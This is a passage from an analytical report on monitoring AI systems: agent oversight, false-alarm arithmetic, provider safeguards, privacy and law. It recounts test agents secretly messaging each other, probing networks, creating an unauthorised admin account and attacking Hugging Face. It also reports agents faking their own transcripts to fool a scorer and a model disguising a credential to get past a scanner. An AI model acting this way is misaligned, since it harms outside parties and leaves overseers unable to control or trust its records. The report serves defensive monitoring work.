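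These agents were supposed to be isolated, so even one message between them was abnormal. By 13 July they had posted about 58 messages each. The difficulty was in recognising the folder names as messages.

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one, so agents stuck on such tasks would have been a good place to start looking for abnormal exchanges.

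### When OpenAI noticed

OpenAI's report also lists what its staff and software noticed before and after the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Where it appeared | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a note asking others for a missing file | Shared software service | An internal team saw similar notes, and forbidden internet access, around 26 May |
| 27 June | Agents probed many network ports | Internal network | A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop |
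| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity made the service unavailable | Shared software service | An alert led staff to an unauthorised administrator account. They rebuilt the service, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents created a new board and attacked Hugging Face | Agents' transcripts, shared service, Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
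| 19 July | Unusual calls involving identities and permissions | Internal accounts | A security tool raised an alert, and the next day OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. The table gives stronger support to the claim that it failed to act. OpenAI made the connection 55 days after the internal team's observation in May. During that time, alerts led staff to the agents' activity three times, but only the third, on 19 July, led them to make the connection. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know in early July that the board existed or why it mattered.

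Most of the signals that raised alerts were familiar from computer security, such as port probing, a service failure and strange account activity. They pointed to a problem with a machine or an account, but none directly showed the most unusual fact, that hundreds of separate agents were working together.

METR's team read agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, and took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, and there was so much text that METR had to rely heavily on AI agents it calls "often-unreliable" to analyse it. METR didn't investigate how OpenAI detected the incident, so the dates in the table come from OpenAI's own account.

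### Can investigators trust the record?

Some agents also falsified parts of their own transcripts. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of those it examined. In one test, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST" because the agent had secretly run a different command instead.

This is like the forged message described earlier, but the false message came from the agent's own tools. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and METR saw no sign in their reasoning that they were trying to fool people. The cases METR found were small tests, though it couldn't rule out better-disguised ones.

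OpenAI's report states that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This seems to conflict with METR's finding of altered results in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless OpenAI means a different set of logs. Neither report resolves the discrepancy.

OWASP recommends keeping logs in storage that the agent can't modify and that reveals any tampering. This would stop an agent from deleting an old entry, but the log would still contain a false result if the tool's output was already false when it arrived. To catch that, an investigator needs to compare the log with a second source, such as a record from the machine that ran the command.

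### Single actions and whole sequences

Many safeguards for agents check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions, asking the user to approve sensitive ones and allowing the rest. OpenAI argued in July that such checks are inadequate for models that work alone for hours or days, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would have approved.

In one example, a scanner stopped a model from using a credential to look for other systems' solutions to a problem. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it. The new call might have looked harmless on its own, but someone who had seen the earlier block would have immediately understood that the model was trying to get around the scanner, especially since it openly explained what it was doing.

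OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops and looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect the work and let the session continue if the alarm was false. Unlike Zavrak's detector, the monitor can intervene before the session ends. But running a model over a growing history takes more computation than running it over one call.

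To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It gave no numbers, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was. Its examples of low severity are also debatable. Many security teams would want to know about one of them, in which the model tried, without good reason and without success, to log in to other employees' computing environments.

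Checking actions one at a time can still catch many dangerous ones. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran its existing reviewer, which checks individual tool calls that need extra permissions, on some of the agents' transcripts. In these preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. Some actions, such as trying to use a stranger's password, are alarming regardless of what came before. Reading the whole sequence helps most with steps that look innocent on their own.

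A monitor that follows one session can also miss connections between sessions. In a random sample of 30 agents from the message board, METR found that nine had taken on work that led back to a single coordinating agent. Separate monitors might have detected that the nine agents were drifting from their tasks, but they would have needed links between the sessions to identify the common source.

OWASP suggests several checks across agents for this reason. One looks for agents that split a large request into parts small enough to avoid approval. Another looks for agents that each read a permitted part of a restricted dataset and could combine the parts. A company can also plant decoy files that no legitimate task would lead to, and investigate any agent that opens one.

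These monitors work only where they have been installed. OpenAI published its description of the new monitor on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. It reported no serious circumvention since restoring limited access to the long-running model. But it had monitored models' reasoning mainly in internal coding work, which did not include the cyber tests. OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every job in which a model can use tools.

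OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans, but the company made the claim after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert might not have been enough to prevent the break-in. On 27 June, staff had already traced an alert to the right test and found the message board, but they let the test continue.

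## False alarms, thresholds and what is done after an alert

An alert like the one at OpenAI on 27 June helps only if somebody has time to investigate it and a sensible way to decide what to do next. A provider that watches its customers' traffic may get thousands of alerts a day, most of them false.

### Ten thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which one in 10,000 is abusive. Its detector catches 95% of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it raises 950 true alerts (95% of 1,000) and about 10,000 false ones (0.1% of 9,999,000), so its precision, the share of alerts that are true, is about 9%.

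The general formula is

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of requests that are abusive, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. When abuse is rare and detection is good, precision depends mainly on how π compares with f. Here f is ten times as large as π, so there are roughly ten false alarms for every true one.

If each review takes ten minutes, a day's alerts would occupy about 228 people for an eight-hour shift. Reviewers who see ten false alarms for every real case may also start to assume that alerts are false and dismiss some of the real ones. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a guide to handling incidents with advanced models, lists data overload among the difficulties of monitoring.

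The provider could raise the detector's threshold so that it flags only the most suspicious requests. Suppose this cuts the false positive rate to 0.01% but also cuts detection to 70%. The provider would then get 700 true alerts and 1,000 false ones a day. Precision would rise to 41%, but the detector would miss 300 abusive requests a day, up from 50.

### Adding a second check

A second check on the flagged requests usually works better. For example, it might keep 95% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones.

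| | Abusive requests | Honest requests | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | – |
| Flagged by the first check | 950 | About 10,000 | 9% |
| Still flagged after the second | About 900 | About 100 | 90% |

The remaining alerts would occupy 21 reviewers. The second check also discards some true alerts, which lowers detection from 95% to about 90%.

This calculation assumes that the two checks err independently, meaning the second is no more likely to flag an honest request because the first did. Often that isn't true, because both checks process the same text and may have been trained on similar examples. Almost any classifier is likely to flag a toxicologist's question about nerve agents, for instance. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 false alarms come from such specialists, and the second check keeps half of them, along with 1% of the other 9,000. Then 590 false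 alarms remain and precision is about 60%.

Running the same check again on the same request adds no information. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns developers that if they resubmit a refused request to the same model, its classifiers will refuse it again.

A second check therefore helps most if it uses different information from the first. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* describes the system that OpenAI uses mainly on its own training runs and its staff's agents. A probe that takes little compute screens the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a model that reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool calls. If that model also flags the activity, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can look up the purpose of the test. In sensitive work, OpenAI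 also compares the transcript with network records before it alerts a person. The first two stages might flag an agent for attacking a server, and the investigating agent might then clear it because the attack fits the test's stated purpose.

Later checks can't catch abuse that the first check, a probe, misses. OpenAI therefore also sends the next stage a random 5% of the activity that the probe clears. If reviewing that sample revealed three real problems, the probe would probably have missed about 60 in total, though three cases are too few for a precise estimate.

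Concentrating on accounts where abuse is more common also raises precision. If one request in 100 from new accounts were abusive, the first check alone would have a precision of about 91% on them. Anthropic took a similar approach when it stopped developers from editing the conversation that precedes Claude's encrypted reasoning, which copiers do to make Claude reveal that reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the restriction at first covered only accounts created from 31 August 2026, because abuse was most concentrated in new accounts. Honest newcomers also had to adapt their software, since developers edit earlier messages for ordinary reasons too, such as shortening a long history. The restriction covers every API account on two later models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

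### One detector, several false positive rates

The 10,000 false alarms in the first example could be spread across 10,000 customers, one each, or concentrated on ten customers who get 1,000 each. The rate per request is 0.1% either way, but if the provider has a million honest accounts, the rate per account is 1% when the alarms are spread out and 0.001% when they are concentrated.

A safeguard that affects a tiny share of all traffic can still affect a large share of the requests from a few organisations. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), quotes Anthropic's estimate that one safeguard on Claude Fable 5 would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations send an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect at least 30% of their requests.

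The MMD detector's 0.3% false alarm rate is per window of 1,500 requests. On 10 million requests a day, that would mean only 20 false alarms, but each would cover 1,500 requests. A fair comparison would run the detectors on the same traffic and count the abusers each one finds, the honest customers it flags and the hours of review it creates.

### Matching the response to the evidence

How sure a provider needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let p be the probability that a flagged customer is an abuser, B the benefit of acting if they are, and C the harm of acting if they aren't. Acting is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)C, which is the same as

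p > C / (B + C).

If wrongly asking a customer for verification does a twentieth as much harm as asking an abuser does good, the provider should ask whenever p is above about 5%. If wrongly suspending a customer does four times as much harm as suspending an abuser does good, p has to be above 80%. An alert from the first check puts p at 9%, which would justify asking for verification but not suspending the customer. Alerts from two checks would justify suspension if the checks are independent, which puts p at 90%, but not if they tend to make the same mistakes, which puts it at 60%. Nobody can measure B and C this exactly, but the resulting ranking of responses is fairly robust.

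| Response | Evidence it needs | What a mistake costs an honest customer |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event for later review | One weak signal, such as unusual volume | Some privacy |
| Slow the account down | Several weak signals, or a sudden jump in use | Delays, which some services can't tolerate |
| Ask for verification | A pattern with both innocent and guilty explanations | Time, and personal or business documents |
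| Block the request | A confident judgement about that request's content | One lost answer |
| Suspend the account | Strong evidence about the account, or rapidly growing damage | All work stops until somebody reviews the case |
| Ban the customer | Several independent kinds of evidence, reviewed by a person | Lasting loss of access |
| Notify others | Evidence that the recipient can check, or that the law requires the provider to report | Investigation, arrest or a damaged reputation |

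The order isn't strict, because blocking one request can be milder than slowing down a whole account, especially if a hospital depends on that account. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company responds to misuse by cutting the number of prompts per hour for all customers except those it has already approved as safety-critical, such as emergency services. They also recommend that developers write such restrictions into their contracts so that customers can prepare an alternative.

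When a thief is spending $150 a minute on a stolen key, the provider should suspend the key before confirming the theft, because the owner can recover more easily from an hour's interruption than from the bill. Anthropic took a gentler approach to customers whose login sessions had been stolen. Subscription Insider's *Anthropic Refunds Claude Users After Stolen Sessions Drain Usage* reports that the company signed them out and promised to refund the charges it identified as unauthorised.

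OpenAI treats a serious alert about its own training runs as true until staff can show otherwise. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's highest-priority alerts go to its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a September case in which the system flagged a model's escape to the internet within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. This rule suits a company that is pausing its own work, but if it were applied to the customers in the earlier example, it would shut out thousands of honest people a day whenever reviewers fell behind.

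Bans are common enough that even a small error rate affects many accounts. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). If 1% of those bans were mistakes, the company wrongly banned 14,500 accounts, or about 79 a day.

The evidence should be strongest when a provider reports a person to an outside organisation. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 12,614 reports of child sexual abuse material it had found through hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued material. A fingerprint match is much stronger evidence than a classifier's score, so it is reassuring that matches account for about 85% of Anthropic's child-safety reports in that period.

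Written threats are harder to judge because a threat, a story and an outburst can use the same words. Citing The Verge, Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* reports that Anthropic passed a Florida customer's messages to the police in September 2026, and that she faces a charge with a maximum sentence of 15 years. Before messages go to the police, a person should read the whole conversation and look for a real target and a plan.

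### Appeals

An appeal lets customers supply information that isn't in their traffic, such as a security tester's contract or a scientist's employer. To appeal, they need to know that the provider acted against them and roughly why. An exact explanation would help attackers, so providers have to compromise on how much they reveal. The API response described in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* usually names the category of a refusal, such as biology, without revealing what triggered it. Developers whose prompts trigger the safeguard against extracting the model's reasoning can reword them and, if that fails, send the request's ID to the support team.

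Successful appeals are a poor measure of how many of a provider's bans are mistaken. Suppose 500 of 10,000 bans are wrong, 100 of those customers appeal, and reviewers reinstate 80 of them. The provider would have reversed 0.8% of its bans, although 5% were mistakes. Some customers don't appeal because they have already opened an account with a competitor. To estimate the true error rate, the provider could have reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans without seeing the original decision.

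### Charging for blocked requests

When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Bricken and colleagues told developers that Anthropic didn't bill for the input to a request that its classifiers blocked before any output. Anthropic has since begun charging its usual rates for such refusals in three categories: biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. If another Claude model then answers the request, the customer pays for both attempts.

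Anthropic says it does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose the three categories because it measured few false positives in them, as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity refusals that arrive before any output.

The charge could deter attackers. An attacker who succeeds once in 500 attempts now has to pay for all 500, while an honest customer who has one request in 1,000 wrongly blocked would barely notice the cost. But the charge deters only people who pay their own bills, and when a key is stolen, the bill goes to the key's owner rather than the thief.

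In a post titled *Issue* on Google's developer forum, a user complained that Gemini 3.1 Pro customers were paying for computing that produced nothing of value when the model refused a request, that a hidden safety prompt caused the refusals, and that the previous model had blocked such requests for free. The first objection also applies to Anthropic's charge for refusals, but the objection about secrecy doesn't, because Anthropic labels each refusal and lists the categories it bills for.

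Anthropic also tells customers, in *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*, that it bills only for successful calls, not for failed requests. This doesn't strictly contradict charging for refusals, because its API technically counts a refusal as a successful response. But a customer who read only the billing page could reasonably expect to pay nothing for a refusal.

Whether it is fair to charge for refused requests depends on what share of them involved abuse, and Anthropic hasn't published that figure. It reports a false positive rate of under 0.1% for its classifier against copying. Even at that rate, most of the charges could fall on honest customers if only one request in 10,000 were abusive, though abuse is probably much more common than that among requests for a model's reasoning.

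Anthropic's documentation says that refusals for extracting reasoning usually come from prompts that ask for the model's thinking in its answer, for instance in a scratchpad or a "reasoning" field. Many developers have written such prompts without intending to copy Claude. A classifier that flags one of these prompts has correctly identified the request, but this doesn't show that the customer meant any harm. The documentation doesn't say whether Anthropic counts the refusal of such a prompt as a false positive when the developer meant no harm.

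The charge was still in force in late November 2026, though Anthropic says the categories may change as it keeps measuring its error rates. The provider could improve the policy by waiving the charge for a customer's first few refusals. This would spare most honest customers and save a large copying operation little per account. Copiers with thousands of accounts would save more in total, so the provider would have to apply the waiver to linked accounts as a group.

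### Weaker answers without a warning

Anthropic's other disputed response was the safeguard that affected about 0.03% of Claude Fable 5's traffic. It applied to requests for help building advanced language models, such as designing the systems that train them. Claude would give a less useful answer instead of refusing, and the user wouldn't know. Anthropic said it might do this by altering the prompt, adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity to steer its behaviour, or retraining a small part of the model.

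Anthropic restricted these requests because it was concerned that recent models could speed up their own development, and because its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. It explained why it kept the safeguard secret in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic believed that an invisible one could be narrower, with very few false positives, and so be ready sooner.

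This has some merit, because an attacker learns from every refusal and learns much less from a vague answer. However, a well-funded laboratory could detect the weakening by sending Claude problems with known answers, while an honest researcher would be more likely to trust the answer and waste a week on a bad design.

Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Users can't appeal a decision they don't know about, so the secrecy also removes the main way to discover mistakes, and nobody outside the company could have checked its claim of very few false positives. Once users know that some answers are deliberately made worse, they have a reason to doubt any disappointing answer in that field.

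Anthropic abandoned the secrecy within days. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that the API would give a reason for each refusal. The company apologised and called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff". By November its documentation listed the development of competing models as an ordinary category of refusal, so the objection to secrecy no longer applies to this safeguard. It is now one of the three refusal categories that Anthropic bills for.

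The objection to the restriction itself still applies, because Anthropic continues to limit these requests. One critic quoted in Fortune argued that a laboratory worried about AI speeding up AI research should stop using its own best model for that work and let everyone else use it. This would slow the leading company, but it could also help competitors catch up, and they might not show the same restraint.

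### What monitoring costs in computing

In its August 2026 announcement, OpenAI estimated the overhead of monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", a figure that has since been widely repeated. Inference compute is the computing a model uses to generate its output. OpenAI added that the overhead varies a lot between training and evaluation workloads.

The 20% figure is the extra computing that monitoring adds to the work being monitored, not a share of all OpenAI's computing. That work includes training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. If it made up 30% of the company's inference, monitoring would add 6% to the total. The figure does not cover screening customers for abuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a spokesperson described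 it as a cost of internal research.

Anthropic's estimate for its probe and classifier was only about 1%, but that system checks individual exchanges for a narrow range of content. OpenAI's reviewers check long sequences of reasoning and tool calls for many kinds of misbehaviour.

The computing needed for monitoring also depends on how much of the traffic reaches the stages that use the most of it. If a reviewing model uses half as much computing as the work it reviews, reviewing a random 5% of that work would add 2.5% to the computing used, and reviewing all of it would add 50%. By October, OpenAI was sending work from its most advanced training runs and its staff's coding agents straight to the reviewing model, without first screening it with the probe, which uses little computing. This is safer if the probe might miss something new, but it gives up most of the reduction in computing that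 screening provides.

A provider can also make a model easier to monitor by using more computing. OpenAI tested how well monitors can follow models' written reasoning and found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and that its reasoning is easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more inference computing to do this, on every request, including legitimate ones.

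## Who can see the traffic and who is responsible for watching it

Extra computing power doesn't help a company that can't see the traffic it needs to judge. A request from an employee's laptop may pass through the office network, a company gateway, an application and a cloud host before it reaches a model, and the people who run each of these systems have different records.

### Six vantage points

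| Position | What an observer there can learn | What the observer usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| User's device | Which program opened a connection, who was running it and what else it did | Agents that run in the cloud or in a virtual machine |
| Network | The time, size and destination of encrypted connections | The content, the program that sent it, and laptops used elsewhere |
| Company gateway | The content of requests sent through it, and often the employee behind each | Requests that take another route |
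| Cloud host | The customer's account, permissions and use of other cloud services | The person using the customer's application |
| Application's operator | The end user, and that user's history in the application | What the same user does elsewhere |
| Model's provider | The content, the model's reasoning and patterns across customers | The end user behind an intermediary, and events on the customer's machine |

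The device is the best place to find out which program is calling a model. Canale and Soulis point out that, on the network, an approved application and an employee's own script look the same if they call the same provider. Methods such as AgentPrint can indicate which agent probably produced the traffic, but they don't identify the program or the person. Tools that compare network traffic with a catalogue miss any application the catalogue doesn't list, including one of Microsoft's tools that recognises more than 31,000 cloud applications.

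A model that runs entirely on the laptop sends no traffic to the other five positions, so only someone with access to the device can detect it.

### Finding unapproved agents on company laptops

In November 2026, Canale and Soulis tested an open-source detector for agents that employees run without permission. Once an hour, the detector lists the programs running on a Windows laptop and compares each connection with a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. If a program is connected to one of these services and is also running commands, the detector reports a probable agent. It also searches for installed AI products, their settings and traces of recent use. It doesn't read prompts or block anything, but it shows the employee a notice about the company's policy.

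The researchers ran 12 artificial agents and nine ordinary programs on one laptop, five times each. Three of the ordinary programs were the "behavioural twins" described earlier, which act like agents but contact services that aren't AI models. The table shows how many agents and ordinary programs each method flagged in most runs.

| Detection method | Agents flagged, out of 12 | Ordinary programs flagged, out of 9 |
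|---|---:|---:|
| Names of known AI products | 0 | 0 |
| Script connected to the internet and running commands | 9 | 4 |
| Any program connected to the internet and running commands | 10 | 4 |
| The researchers' detector | 12 | 0 |

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers fixed two faults after seeing earlier results from the same test, so some of the cases were no longer new to the detector. Nine ordinary programs are also too few to show that false alarms are rare.

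Timing is a bigger problem. Many AI services share network addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector identifies the services from the domain names that Windows has recently looked up. Windows discards these names after one to five minutes, but an agent can keep one connection open for hours. In a separate experiment, 12 connections stayed open for six minutes, and the detector couldn't identify any of them after 295 seconds. If an agent kept such a connection open for an hour, a single scan at a random moment would have at most about a one in twelve chance of identifying it.

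Anthropic's service was easier to recognise because the company publishes a range of addresses that it uses only for its API. Other providers could help their customers by doing the same. Even with this advantage, when an agent connected intermittently, the detector found it in only 15 of 40 scans run at random times. It also missed an agent that ran for five seconds between scans, and another that ran inside a virtual Linux system on the same laptop.

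The study describes what an observer on the device can find, but it can't show how common unapproved agents are or how many false alarms a whole company would get. Canale and Soulis propose a trial on real employees' laptops to measure both.

### Normal from every position

Suppose an employee of an insurance company writes a script that summarises medical claims. The insurer has approved one AI tool, but the script reaches a model through a relay whose web address has no obvious connection to AI.

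On the laptop, a program reads 400 files overnight and sends them to a website, as a backup program would. An observer on the network sees a few megabytes of encrypted data going to an ordinary address. The company's gateway records nothing unusual because the script doesn't use it. The relay's operator sees a paying customer who wants documents summarised. The cloud host sees the relay's usual volume of requests, and the provider sees a routine, permitted task.

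The interaction looks abnormal only if someone combines the laptop's records with the provider's. The laptop's records show that an unapproved program sent the files, but not that they went to an AI model. The provider can read the insurer's name in the claims, but it doesn't know that the insurer never agreed to use this reseller. Together, the records show that patients' medical details are going to a company the insurer has no contract with.

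In all five runs, Canale and Soulis' detector missed an agent that used a relay like this.

If the insurer learned from another company that the address belonged to a relay, it could find the leak by searching its own laptops for connections to that address, without the provider's copies of the conversations. Sharing one such fact is much easier to justify than pooling everyone's traffic.

### Detection and privacy

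The insurer might be even more alarmed to learn that a provider was storing its patients' claims, although the stored claims would help to uncover the leak. Businesses buy short retention, or none, partly to avoid the risk of having such data stored. The Frontier Model Forum says that stored logs are a cheap way to find patterns that real-time detection missed and to study a classifier's blind spots, but that comprehensive logging raises serious privacy concerns.

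Retention matters most for slow abuse. The patient copier in an earlier example collected 100 answers a day for 100 days to reach the 10,000 it needed. An investigator who examined the account on day 100 could read at most 3,000 of the requests under OpenAI's default limit of 30 days, and none under zero retention. Keeping everything for 100 days would preserve the whole campaign, but a thief or a careless employee could then expose 100 days of every honest customer's conversations.

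As a compromise, a provider could delete the text of each exchange and keep only a risk score and a category. It could then count an account's warnings over many months, but it couldn't search old conversations for an attack it had only just learned to recognise. OpenAI ran that kind of search when it looked for prompts related to the extraction attempts of July 2026.

Another option is to check customers more carefully before giving them access. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that access controls without detailed monitoring may suit people who work with sensitive or classified information. This protects their privacy but makes a stolen account more valuable, because nobody is closely watching how the thief uses it.

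Deleting content doesn't remove every privacy problem. Canale and Soulis warn that their detector's hourly reports, which contain no prompts, together form a timeline of when each employee works with an agent.

Providers take different approaches. Some Claude models on AWS are available only to customers who agree to share data, while Axios reported that OpenAI had previewed a safety system for customers with zero data retention.

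### Patterns without conversations

Anthropic's Clio, a system that the company described in December 2024, was an early attempt to study how people use a model without having analysts read their conversations. It works in four steps:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation and leaves out details that could identify the user.
2. Software converts the descriptions into vectors and groups the ones with similar meanings.
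3. A model gives each group a title and a summary.
4. The system discards groups that are too small, and a model checks the remaining summaries for private information.

Using Clio, an analyst might learn, without seeing anyone's CV, that many people ask for help with job applications. Anthropic reported that Clio also helped it find a network of automated accounts writing spam for search engines. Each prompt had looked harmless on its own.

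Clio protects privacy by discarding groups with too few accounts, but this also hides some abuse. If the minimum were 50 accounts, a network of 300 accounts that share a template would appear in the results, but one person planning an attack would not. Clio is therefore much better suited to detecting collective anomalies than rare, dangerous individuals.

A summary also can't establish that anyone has done something wrong. A group labelled "questions about nerve agents" could come entirely from toxicologists, and an investigator would have to open some conversations to find out. The privacy protection depends on models reliably leaving out personal details, which is weaker than a mathematical guarantee. Because a model has to process every conversation, the method doesn't satisfy a customer who objects to any analysis.

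By 2025 Anthropic was also using hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises those summaries. This gives reviewers an overview of how people are using the model and helps them choose which cases to open. It is more useful than Clio for investigating individuals but protects their privacy less.

### Advice without legal force

Most documents recommending that companies monitor AI models are not binding. OWASP's "Monitor use" control covers interactions between models as well as between people and models. OWASP says the application's operator or the platform may sometimes be better placed than the provider to do the monitoring, provided that someone clearly communicates the requirements. This is sensible because the operator often knows the end user and the purpose. Without a written agreement, though, each company may assume that another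 is doing the monitoring.

OWASP also recommends recording what agents write to their long-term memory and comparing their stated plans with their later tool calls. It warns that a model's written reasoning is an output and may not describe the computation that produced its action.

RAND's *Operate* recommends tamper-evident logs of all inputs and outputs. For models that an organisation uses internally, it also recommends automated anomaly detection that can block suspicious traffic. Its list for models in products sold to outsiders includes rate limits and monitoring for misuse, but not that control. The omission is strange because a company knows much less about outside users than about its own staff.

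Microsoft labels monitoring a "Must have" in its security guidance, but that doesn't make it a legal duty. It advises companies to collect prompts, responses, user IDs and records of data access in one place, and to test their detection with simulated attacks. Most of the tools it recommends are its own products. A company that followed the advice would be well prepared to investigate an incident, but it would also hold the kind of detailed record that privacy-conscious customers want to avoid.

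### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act's logging rules cover only "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require both the supplier and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The organisation must also monitor how the system works, and the supplier must keep collecting information about its performance after the sale.

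The Digital Omnibus, a law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties, according to the National Law Review.

| Legal duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Logging and monitoring under the AI Act | Suppliers and users of high-risk systems in listed fields, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
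| Reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents under the AI Act | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Data protection under the GDPR | Organisations that process personal data, including employers that monitor staff | Already in force |

Article 12 sets no retention period, although OWASP claims that it calls for companies to keep records for several years. The six-month minimum comes from the other two articles, and other laws may require longer retention.

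A developer who builds a hiring tool on Claude would normally be the supplier of the high-risk system and have the logging duties for it. Anthropic would have separate duties as the maker of the general-purpose model. None of these articles mentions stolen API keys or distillation, so a provider that looks for them is mostly protecting its customers and its own business. At least in draft form, China's rules on humanlike services required closer monitoring of individual conversations, because providers had to assess users' emotions.

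Other laws restrict monitoring. Canale and Soulis explain that under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an employer should collect only the data it needs and tell employees about it. It usually can't rely on their consent, because an employee is rarely free to refuse. In France, an employer with at least 50 staff must also consult the works council before introducing tools that can monitor employees. A company could therefore break the law by installing a detector without telling employees, or by following Microsoft's advice to log every prompt, even if this improved its security.

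### Sharing warnings between companies

A provider that bans a copier can't see whether the copier has moved to a competitor. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have voluntarily agreed to warn one another about such threats. The Forum's *Progress Update* says they share information about weaknesses in models, dangerous capabilities, and attempts to manipulate or gain unauthorised access to models. This includes collections of jailbreaks and "indicators", which are clues that another company can look for in its own records.

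Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

A think tank cited in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists account details, network origins, behaviour patterns and hashed prompts as useful indicators. By sharing a hash, one provider can let another check whether it has received the same prompt without revealing the text. But changing one word produces a different hash, and the copiers in Anthropic's data-analyst example sent tens of thousands of variations. For such campaigns, the wording of the shared template would be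 a more useful indicator than hashes of whole prompts.

### Competition law

The companies that share these warnings are competitors, and antitrust law restricts what competitors can agree on. If they exchanged customer details or jointly refused to serve someone, a court might treat that as an attempt to limit competition. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* reports that the three companies were unsure how much they could legally share.

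The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. This helps explain why Bloomberg reported that the companies were cooperating while Just Security complained that they were not working together to stop the copying.

A bill introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026 would protect companies that share information about certain AI security risks. The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address those risks, and they would have to limit other uses of the information they received. The bill covers distillation only when the copying is done by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran and poses a significant threat to national security.

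The Just Security article supports the bill, and its authors' organisation advised the sponsors. It argues that government guidance wouldn't be enough, because guidance wouldn't prevent lawsuits from private companies or under state law. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller is less worried and argues that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. The disagreement was still unresolved in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether joint safety work needed special protection.

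The July bill would protect the exchange of narrow technical indicators, and it would also protect agreements between competitors to delay products if they notified the Justice Department first. The case for the first protection is stronger, because a company can learn almost nothing about its competitors' plans from a list of relay addresses, while a joint delay directly reduces what customers can buy, even if the companies have a good reason for it.

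Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports on another, more modest bipartisan proposal, which would develop federal guidance on countering these attacks and bring companies together to work on cyber defence.

Another limit is that SpaceXAI and smaller developers don't belong to the Forum, as Just Security notes. A copier blocked by the members could move to a company that never received the warning. The Forum says it plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models.

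### People listed by mistake

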